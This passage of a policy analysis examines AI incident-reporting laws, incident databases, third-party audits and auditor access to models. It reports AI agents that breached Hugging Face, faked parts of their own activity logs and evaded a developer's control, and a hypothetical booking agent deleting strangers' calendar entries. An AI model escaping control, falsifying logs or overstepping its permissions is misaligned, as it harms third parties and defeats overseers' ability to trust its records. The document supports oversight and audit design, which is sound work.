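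OpenAI itself later called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. That supports the other side, because the law lists evading a developer's control among the kinds of conduct that could cause a catastrophe. Even so, a lawyer could reasonably argue that the attack showed what the models could already do, but not that mass casualties had become materially more likely.

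#### What California decided

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local, which reported his statement, that SB 53 is not intended to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so he may not have known about the faked logs. His view is also not a court ruling. California's Attorney General has announced an investigation into the hack and could reach a different conclusion.

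The timing illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the definition. Somebody has to know whether the model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown to decide whether an event is reportable, but a government would hope to learn those things from the report. The company makes the first judgement in private, and an official can correct it only if the event becomes public in some other way. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

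### Deadlines and secrecy

A California developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the law's text in AGORA, the developer has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model on the state's reporting form.

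Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and keep the 24-hour rule for emergencies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) starts the reporting period when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. That may be stricter than California's standard of "discovering" an incident, because a company would find it harder to delay reporting until it had finished investigating. WAND's *AI regulation* quotes a description of the Illinois rules as closely mirroring New York's.

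None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI disclose sooner. It made the connection on 20 July and went public on 21 July, while Illinois would have given it until 23 July and California until 4 August. A bigger problem would have been how little the report had to contain. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders needed to know, including how hard the test environment was to leave, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether there had been earlier warnings, and what would change before testing resumed. A company could fill in California's form correctly without answering any of these questions.

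The public may not see incident reports made to the state, because California exempts them from its public records law and the Illinois amendment does the same. California's Attorney General and emergency office may share reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the emergency office must also give the legislature and governor an annual summary that combines incidents and removes names. Illinois must produce its first summary by January 2029.

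Some secrecy is justified, because a report may describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and companies may be franker if they don't expect their reports to become public. But neither exemption has an end date, so a report stays secret even after the company has fixed the flaw. The summaries may not make up for this, because with only a few frontier developers and perhaps a handful of incidents a year, the office will have to be vague to avoid identifying the company.

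KQED contrasts this with California's data breach rules, which require a hacked company to disclose that it lost people's data. The law can therefore put a heavier duty to disclose on the victim of an agent's attack than on the company whose agent carried it out.

#### Reports from the public

According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in California through the same confidential portal that developers use. Hugging Face, for example, could have used it on 16 July without waiting for OpenAI.

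The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. A member of the public also has to explain why the event qualifies. A victim will rarely know whether the model was large enough to count as a frontier model, let alone whether it deceived its developer. Ben could fill in the form, but a lost birthday party doesn't fit any of the categories.

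### Attempts to change California's law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a rule requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

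OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents. It defines these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

This would fill an important gap by covering models before their release. But the definition is narrow. It joins its two conditions with "and", so an agent that shut down a stranger's website without reading anything confidential might not qualify. Ben's case would meet neither condition, because the events firm's login allowed the agent to edit the calendar and the calendar was not secret. A duty to monitor helps outsiders only if it comes with a duty to report.

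In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, thinks the cost of such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI itself had warned a year earlier that young companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. Kimura adds that the rules may be necessary anyway, which seems right. His worry about cost applies much more to continuous monitoring than to a short incident report.

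Arnold and Llerena propose a broader rule that would require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks, for example because it was unexpected, revealed advanced hacking ability or exposed a failed safeguard. Events in broad categories would need only brief reports, while those in the narrow categories of today's laws could require longer ones. In an emergency, a company could send a simple notice first and explain later. Officials could investigate, and could adjust the categories as they learn which events matter.

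One objection is that a company that must report what it finds has a reason to look less carefully. Arnold and Llerena accept this, and suggest minimum standards for risk assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. The minimum standards are the better idea, because outsiders couldn't learn from anonymous reports whose agent had done what.

#### What has passed

No amendment to SB 53's incident rules appears to have passed by early December 2026. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. Governor Newsom signed a separate law in September on outside assessments of AI systems. His office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the annual review that the law requires covers the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer, not the definition of an incident, which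 would take another act of the legislature to change.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced such an act, AB 1, on 7 December, the first day of the new session. It would extend the definition to cover incidents like those of the summer, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The emergency office could also order a company to disclose information about an incident, which would help answer the questions that the present form leaves out.

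*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly endorses the bill, lists the Speaker of the Assembly as a co-author and the Attorney General as a sponsor. It also says the bill would cover models trained with a tenth of the computing power that SB 53 now requires, which would bring in more developers. Congress could still block the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal law that would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

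### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents. Since August 2025, one has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to tell the AI Office about serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for these reports, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for severe disruption of critical infrastructure.

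The other duty covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Their providers must normally report serious incidents within 15 days, and sooner after a death. Unlike any of the American laws, the duty also covers deployers, the organisations closest to the harm, which must inform the provider and the authorities when they identify a serious incident. The duty will apply from December 2027, along with most of the other high-risk rules.

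Europe's definition of a serious incident is also broader than the American one. It includes serious harm to a single person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that unlawfully rejected women's job applications could cause a serious incident under this definition without injuring anybody or deceiving its developer.

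The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's rules may not apply to the model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI says this one is for internal use only. Agents running on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so the company may have had to report some of the events but not the most important ones.

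Ben would be no better off in Europe, because a booking agent is not a high-risk system and one lost booking is not serious harm. Neither duty requires anyone to publish the reports. The AI Office may learn more than California does, but outsiders will depend on what it chooses to release.

### Voluntary incident databases

The public can already learn more about individual events from public incident databases than it will from the American states' summaries, because anyone can read the entries, which often name the companies involved. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors attach news stories and other public reports to each incident. It includes near misses as well as harms, and it has no minimum for model size, company revenue or the number of people hurt. The OECD runs a similar monitor that uses software to find incidents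 in the news.

The two incident databases can only collect what somebody has noticed and made public. Their editors cannot demand logs or make a company answer. In early July 2026, neither database could have listed the hijacked German website as an OpenAI incident, because nobody had publicly connected the hijacking to OpenAI. Editors can check that a newspaper made a claim, but they often cannot check whether the claim is right.

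An incident database also can't measure how often agents go wrong. Its totals rise when journalists take an interest, and it misses harms they don't consider newsworthy. The AI Agent Index similarly reflects what people look for. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, and they link the documented incidents to prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a web page, hijacks it. Security researchers look for that flaw, but few people look for less visible harms, such as an agent deleting other people's bookings.

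Suppose the same booking agent has removed entries from forty village calendars. Each hall's manager assumes the loss was a mix-up, no local newspaper covers it, and no database receives a report. If the calendar software had stored a signed identifier with each deletion, the managers could have seen that an agent was responsible and reported the same product by name. A database could then have linked the forty complaints, each too small for any of the laws to cover.

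## Independent audits required or recognised by law

Auditors can look for problems before they cause harm, whereas an incident database depends on somebody noticing a harm. In a third-party audit, someone independent of an organisation examines it against stated criteria. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement starts in January 2028, so there is no record yet of how well it works. The nearest thing to a trial is a New York City law on hiring software, which had poor results.

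### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer promises in its published framework to test how well each new model can break into computer systems before staff use the model, and to keep it off the internet if it scores above a set threshold. An auditor then checks whether the developer kept this promise.

The auditor first sets the criteria by turning the framework's promise into questions that can be answered: whether the company tested every new model, whether it finished each test before anyone used the model, and whether the models above the threshold had no internet connection. If the framework had promised only "appropriate measures", the auditor could not do this.

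The company being audited usually chooses the auditor and agrees the fee, so the auditor knows that the company will also decide whether to hire it again next year.

The auditor then gathers evidence, such as test results, dated approvals, network records and interviews with the engineers. A network record from a separate system is more reliable than a manager's memory. When the audit covers an AI system, the auditor also has to check whether the model could have edited the evidence, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs in the Hugging Face incident.

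Checking everything would take too long. If the company made 40 versions of its models that year, the auditor might pick ten, including the most capable, and trace each one from its first test to its first use. An auditor with enough access could also rerun some of the tests. The auditor might find that nine of the ten are in order, but that staff connected the tenth to the internet two days before its test results came back.

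The auditor now has to form an opinion on whether one lapse in ten is a slip or a material deviation, meaning one serious enough to change a reader's view of the company. Two competent auditors might disagree, though the lapse is hard to dismiss if the tenth model was also the most capable. The auditor describes the lapse, explains how it happened and recommends a fix, perhaps software that keeps a model offline until someone enters its test score.

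The company then publishes what the law requires. It may install the fix, or a regulator may fine it. If neither happens, the audit produces only a document.

### A company can keep an inadequate promise

This auditor checked whether the company did what it said it would do, not whether the model is safe. The company could pass the audit even if its hacking test were bad or it had set the threshold so high that no model would ever reach it.

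Illinois chose this narrower kind of audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the requirement relatively modest and defends it as such because experts still disagree about how to measure safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that researchers struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure, that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most. Under these conditions, an auditor who had to certify a model as "safe" would mostly be giving a personal opinion.

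The drawback of the narrow approach is that companies write their own criteria, and auditors can't check compliance with a framework that is too vague to violate. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes one existing commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input". It wants developers to publish concrete commitments and other states to set substantive standards for what a framework must achieve.

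Even a narrow audit can uncover something important. An auditor who compared OpenAI's written incident response plan with how its staff responded to the early warnings of the Hugging Face attack would have had good questions. In a yearly audit, though, the auditor might well have asked them in December, long after the attack.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, as enacted) requires large frontier developers, which must also publish a framework, to hire an auditor every year. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The audit clause sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028.

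#### Who may be the auditor

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also show that it is competent, including that it has employed or contracted people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

The clause does not say whether selling the developer other services counts as a financial interest. It also does not limit how many years in a row a developer may use the same auditor, or bar the auditor's staff from taking jobs with the developer. Each of these arrangements could make an auditor reluctant to upset a client.

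#### What the auditor sees and reports

The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full versions of documents that the developer redacted for the public. The developer may restrict note-taking, forbid copying and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises. The clause does not mention interviewing staff or running tests on a model, so a developer could allow both or argue that it only owes documents.

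The audit report must explain whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements to address them. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge of them have real authority. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest they have and describe their methods. The lead auditor must sign it.

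The statute limits the audit to the developer's compliance with one section of the Act, which deals with frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and truthful public statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in another section, so an auditor must check whether the developer followed its own plan for responding to incidents but is not required to check whether it reported them to the state. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations.

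#### What the public and the state receive

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The rules on what the developer may redact and how it must explain the redactions are the same as California's.

Under Illinois SB 315, the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive a redacted copy of the audit report, although Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that developers must provide them with the audit report. If these officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still apply the permitted redactions. The legislature seems to have expected some full copies to reach them, because it exempted any such copy from public records requests. But nothing in the audit clause clearly entitles officials to a full copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider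 who reads the whole report.

The Attorney General can sue for penalties if a developer skips its audit or breaks its own framework. The developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and the Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. These uses are a large part of the reports' value to the public. Cooley also advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. A company that conducted its most awkward internal reviews through its lawyers might try to withhold them from the auditor, and the audit clause does not address this.

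### California registers auditors but requires no audits

California's legislature has repeatedly tried to require AI audits. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, lists bills on frontier models, health care, automated decisions and chatbots for children that at some stage included an audit requirement. None had become law with the requirement intact. A version of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, but the enacted law does not.

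On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws, one that recognises outside assessors and one that registers auditors. Neither law requires any company to hire an assessor or auditor.

#### SB 813 and the independent verification organisations

SB 813 creates a category of state-recognised assessor, the independent verification organisation (IVO). According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028. An IVO needs technical expertise, a credible method for assessing risk, and independence from the companies it assesses. It may charge them market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

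The June version of the bill was much stronger and would have set up a commission to write safety standards, including an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum. Amendments in August removed the commission and its standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change but still called a state scheme for IVOs premature.

Lawmakers also dropped a legal protection for developers. An early version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a recognised private body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so a developer can present a good audit and the claimant can argue that the auditor missed the problem. This is fairer to the people an AI system harms, but it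 gives companies less reason to volunteer for audits.

IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding. They don't have to report what they found at any company. A developer could therefore commission an assessment and withhold an unfavourable result.

#### AB 1405 and the registry

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a public state registry may offer or carry out these audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

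Its independence rules are more specific than those in Illinois. Auditors may not assess a system they helped to design or run, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. Staff may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before working for the client, but the final law has no waiting period, so they can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

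One useful rule requires auditors to state the limits of their work, including what they did not assess and any important gaps in their evidence or access. A reader could then tell whether an auditor found no problems because there were none or because the client had restricted the auditor's access. However, the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

Registration is also weak proof of quality. Auditors must submit their procedures and any certifications, but they don't have to pass an exam. The state must declare that listing an auditor is not an endorsement. The public can report misconduct, and the agency may then investigate and remove an auditor. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their own profession's rules instead.

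### Virginia and the federal bill

Virginia is at an earlier stage, with HB 797 directing a legislative commission to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend legislation. Lawmakers could be considering a bill in early 2027, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws.

The most ambitious plan is the federal FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO to assess them continuously.

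The IVO would have to judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which Illinois does not require. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It is hard to see how an auditor would weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of mass death. The bill is more practical about vague frameworks, since a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for them within 180 days.

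It would also require an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each ordinary violation, whereas Illinois's penalties for skipping an audit or failing to follow a framework do not increase daily.

In return, states would lose the power to impose new audit duties for catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary lists Illinois's law as a target, so the bill could replace that state's audits before the first one takes place.

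The sponsor of HB9925 introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September the full House had not taken up any of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). California legislators have another opportunity to consider mandatory audits with the ASSURE Act, introduced on 7 December.

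| Measure | Who faces an audit or assessment | Main question | What the public sees | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly | Did the company follow its framework and disclosure duties? | Summary and redacted report | From January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Companies that volunteer | What risks does the system pose? | No duty to publish findings | IVO criteria due by January 2028 |
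| California AB 1405 | No new duty; auditors must register | Do the company's controls meet state law? | The list of auditors | From January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | How should the state license IVOs? | Not yet settled | Bill possible in early 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers yearly, the largest continuously | Did the company comply, and for the largest, are its safeguards adequate? | Redacted compliance audit | Not passed |

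### New York City tried it first

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is the best available test of mandatory AI audits. It covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

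The audit consists mainly of one calculation. The auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

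For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from only 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Many may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers make that decision privately. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer is obeying the law or ignoring it.

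The city did little to detect violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed its enforcement and found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

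The law's design was partly to blame. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and concluded that the law had failed to establish a working audit regime. It did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, and auditors struggled to get data from their clients.

Illinois has avoided the worst of these mistakes. Its law applies to developers based on computing power and revenue, which are easier to establish than whether software "substantially" assisted a manager. From January 2027, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone will be able to compare that list with the audits on the companies' websites, and with so few companies this should be quick. A developer that never filed would be missing from the list,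 but it would be much harder to overlook than a medium-sized employer in New York City.

### The client pays

Supporters of AI audits often point to financial audits. The Transparency Coalition argues that accounting firms risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts, and that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. It cites Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed after Enron's fraud came out.

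The same example also supports the opposite conclusion. Andersen had a valuable reputation to protect and still approved Enron's accounts. Enron was an important client that paid the firm more for consulting and other services than for its audit. The threat of ruin does little to deter an auditor when ruin is unlikely and the loss of a client would be immediate.

After Enron, Congress stopped relying on auditors' reputations alone and passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, barred those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the partner leading an audit to step aside after five years. Illinois's law has none of these three protections. California's has a weaker version of the first, because its agency may investigate auditors after a complaint, and part of the second, because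 auditors may not check their own work.

Even financial audits with these protections can miss fraud, and AI audits are likely to be harder in one respect. Accountants can ask a bank to confirm how much money a company holds, but nobody outside a developer can confirm how dangerous its unreleased model is.

There is good evidence that changing who hires auditors affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. Because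 the researchers made these changes together, it is unclear how much of the effect came from the common fund and how much from the rechecking. A smokestack reading is also much simpler to recheck than an opinion on a company's internal controls.

Anthropic proposed a similar plan in June 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It calls for public or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. An evaluator would publish a review of a developer's risk report, stating whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the main conclusions. Reviewing redactions would fill a gap in Illinois's law, which doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the developer withheld too much. Anthropic may benefit if its rivals face the same requirements, but that is no reason to reject the idea.

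Under the FRONTIER Act, the companies being audited would still pay the IVOs, and a federal watchdog would report to Congress each year on whether IVOs remain independent of the AI industry. The annual report is better than nothing, but it may show that auditors have become too close to their clients without doing anything to separate them.

### Few standards and few auditors

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had a long time to develop such standards, but according to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one from NIST, the federal standards agency.

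Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, told legislators that the field of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources for complex audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection largely accepted this explanation for why earlier audit requirements had failed. The groups have an obvious interest in delay, but they are right that a poorly qualified auditor can do harm, because a clean report may reassure people who would otherwise have kept asking questions.

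The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the field will grow once the law creates customers for it, and that Illinois has left time for this by delaying audits until 2028. In New York City, auditors did appear once employers needed them, but Groves and colleagues found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. A legal requirement can probably produce enough auditors, but the state still has to make sure they are good.

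The Center suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency publish guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. This seems worth doing soon, before the first auditors' practices become the default standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how thorough an audit was, from a time-limited audit up to continuous checking that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditor. With such a scale, readers could see when one company had passed a much harder audit than another.

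### Audits that would miss the booking agent

None of the American measures would require an audit of the agent that removed Ben's hall booking. The Illinois measure and the FRONTIER Act cover the largest model developers and focus on catastrophic risk. An auditor could find no problems at the company whose model powers the agent and still not discover that the agent deletes strangers' calendar entries.

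Some laws elsewhere require checks based on how a system is used or how many people it reaches. According to Cooley, Vietnam requires independent testing of high-risk AI systems before deployment and again after significant changes. Retesting matters for agents because a new tool or permission can change their risks. The EU requires assessments of certain high-risk systems and, separately, independent audits of very large online platforms. These rules probably wouldn't cover a booking agent either, and auditing every scheduling tool would cost far more than the lost bookings are worth. It would be cheaper to audit a few widely used agents each year, chosen partly from complaints, and test how they treat property that doesn't belong to the user.

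Any such audit would depend on records made when the agent acted. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, considers the FRONTIER Act a step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. An auditor who arrives in March can't use a policy document to reconstruct what an agent did the previous May. Someone must have kept a log in May, stored where neither the agent nor a manager could change it.

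## How much access an auditor needs and what secrecy withholds

Auditors can use a system's logs only if they are allowed to open them. Developers decide how much of a system outsiders can see, and they usually show less than the outsiders ask for. How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. Anyone can find some faults by using an agent often enough, but others are hard to detect from outside.

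### From answers to internal workings

A language model converts text into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation, and produces a score for every word that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a word. Engineers call the numbers inside the layers activations. An auditor can see more or less of this process, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into three kinds.

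With black-box access, the auditor sends requests and reads the replies. To test the booking agent that lost Ben his hall, an auditor could set up a fake calendar with an entry on the requested date and see whether the agent deletes it. A single deletion proves that the fault exists, but finding none is only weak evidence that it doesn't. The developer can make these tests more informative by showing the auditor the model's written reasoning. It can also lend the auditor a version without the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, since the auditor might otherwise mistake a refusal for an inability.

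Grey-box access also lets an auditor see the probabilities and some of the activations, and train the model further on the auditor's own examples. Suppose the agent must choose between "delete" and "ask". A black-box auditor sees only the choice and has to repeat the test to learn how often the agent gets it wrong. An auditor who can see the probabilities might learn from a single run that the chance of "delete" is one in 10,000. Real decisions are rarely this simple, because a deletion may follow from forty earlier choices, but seeing the probabilities can still save many runs.

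White-box access lets an auditor read all of a model's activations and calculate how changing any of them would affect the answer. The auditor can look for internal patterns that accompany lying, or alter the model to bring out behaviour that ordinary questions miss. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried this on a closed commercial model.

Even full access to a model does not show auditors what the company did with it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want auditors to have incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and records of decisions, and to interview the staff involved.

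| What the auditor can examine | What it can establish | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and replies (black-box) | That a fault exists, if it appears in testing | Rare faults, and behaviour that appears only in real use |
| Probabilities and some internals (grey-box) | How likely a particular reply is, with fewer runs | Faults that build up over many steps |
| All internals (white-box) | Whether internal patterns fit the replies | What those patterns mean in unfamiliar situations |
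| Documents and settings | What the agent may do, and what the company says it tested | Whether staff followed the documents |
| Activity logs | What the agent did in real use | Actions that nobody recorded or that someone edited |
| Staff interviews | Who knew about a problem and why they acted as they did | Whatever staff forget or conceal |

In Ben's case, the agent's standing instructions, tools and permissions may be both the most useful information for an auditor and some of the least secret. Charnock and colleagues include them in the minimum that any evaluator should get. A page of settings could show that the agent may delete entries it did not create, a permission that an auditor with access to the model's activations might never think to ask about.

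Still, no single group sees everything an AI system does. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests don't bring out. If an AI system deletes a village hall's bookings, for example, the caretaker has better evidence of it than most engineers at the model's developer.

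### What a few weeks can buy

Evaluators also need time to use their access. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a week or less. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they can rarely design a new test or repeat one that failed for technical reasons.

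Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that combine depth, information and time. AL1 is black-box access with basic information, which they consider suitable for a minor update. AL2 adds output probabilities, the ability to train the model further, and a detailed account of the company's own tests. AL3 adds access to the model's internals and the company's full internal reports. They think the leading developers could offer AL2 now without much risk. But the levels describe tests for dangerous abilities in models, so an auditor of an agent product would also need the builder's records.

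Brundage and colleagues instead grade audits by how much the auditor must rely on the company's word. At the lowest of their four assurance levels, an audit lasts a few weeks and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but they take most of the company's statements at face value. At the next level, auditors spend months rerunning the company's tests and checking its practices, for $1 million or more. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, provided the company isn't actively deceiving them.

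Auditors could detect most concealment only at the third level, and deliberate, well-funded deception only at the fourth. Audits at these levels would cost several million dollars a year, and nobody can yet carry them out. Brundage and colleagues call their estimates highly uncertain. Some of these researchers work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain from a larger market for audits. Their scale still helps readers interpret an audit that finds no deception, because that finding means little if the auditor could not have detected any.

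### Thirty thousand bookings

Rare faults are a problem even for an auditor whom nobody is trying to deceive. Suppose the agent deletes a stranger's entry in a fraction *p* of its runs, and that the runs are independent, so a deletion in one makes a deletion in another neither more nor less likely. A single run then goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion, the auditor needs enough runs to bring this figure down to 0.05:

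*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. A fault in one run in 100 takes about 300 runs to find, and a fault in one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. An auditor who stopped at 10,000 runs would miss the rarer fault 37% of the time.

Even if the agent deletes a stranger's entry in just one of every 10,000 bookings, at a million bookings a month it deletes about 100 strangers' entries each month.

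By the same arithmetic, an auditor who sees no deletions in 1,000 runs can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about three in 1,000. That rate would still allow up to 3,000 deletions a month.

An auditor can manage 30,000 questions to a chatbot because each takes seconds. If an agent takes ten minutes to make a booking, 30,000 bookings take 5,000 hours, or about two days with 100 copies running at once. If the task takes eight hours, the same 100 copies need 100 days, far longer than the EU code's 20 business days. The computing bill grows in proportion. Each run also needs its own working calendar with plausible hirers, because 30,000 runs on one fake hall mostly test how the agent behaves at that hall.

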